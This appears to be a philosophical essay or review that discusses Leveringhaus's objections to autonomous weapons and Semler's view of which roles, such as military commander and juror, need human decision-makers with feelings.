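Leveringhaus thinks that autonomous weapons are problematic at present because they are unpredictable, and acting for moral reasons would not necessarily make them more predictable. He has also argued that these weapons prevent people from revising a decision to kill. A weapon that acted for moral reasons might hold its fire when it saw a stretcher, but a commander who had changed his mind would still be unable to revise the decision.

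The last objection interests Semler most. She imagines machines that are fully responsible for what they do but are not conscious and therefore, she assumes, not moral patients. We could not wrong such a machine, even though it could wrong us. It would have to sacrifice itself to protect a person from even a minor violation of their rights, but it would not wrong us by being hard to love. We could take it apart as a precaution before it had done anything. It could regret a mistake in the sense of wishing it had acted differently, but could not feel bad about it.

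For some jobs, it makes no difference whether the decision-maker has feelings. A mechanic might have to decide whether to move Mel up the queue so that she can get home to her sick cat. Semler thinks Mel needs only a competent mechanic who will consider her request fairly. Feelings may also be unimportant in a single screening appointment with a doctor, but a patient who will see the same doctor for years might want one who could care about her.

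Semler thinks a military commander should be human. A commander who sends a soldier on a mission that may kill her should feel the weight of the decision and have to live with it afterwards. The trust within a unit also depends on feelings that a machine could not return. This is persuasive if the human and the machine would command equally well, as Semler stipulates. If the machine would bring more of the unit home, the soldier might reasonably choose it despite its lack of feelings.

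Semler takes a firmer view of juries, for which she thinks we should always prefer humans. Jurors are supposed to be the defendant's peers, which she takes to mean that they could have been on trial themselves and can take a full part in blaming him or refusing to. A machine that cannot suffer punishment is not a peer in this sense. An innocent defendant might still prefer a jury of machines that could correctly identify him as innocent over human peers who could not. Semler could reply that a verdict also expresses the values of a community, whose members should reach it themselves. That may be a good reason for the community to keep human jurors, but it would be hard to justify to the innocent defendant.
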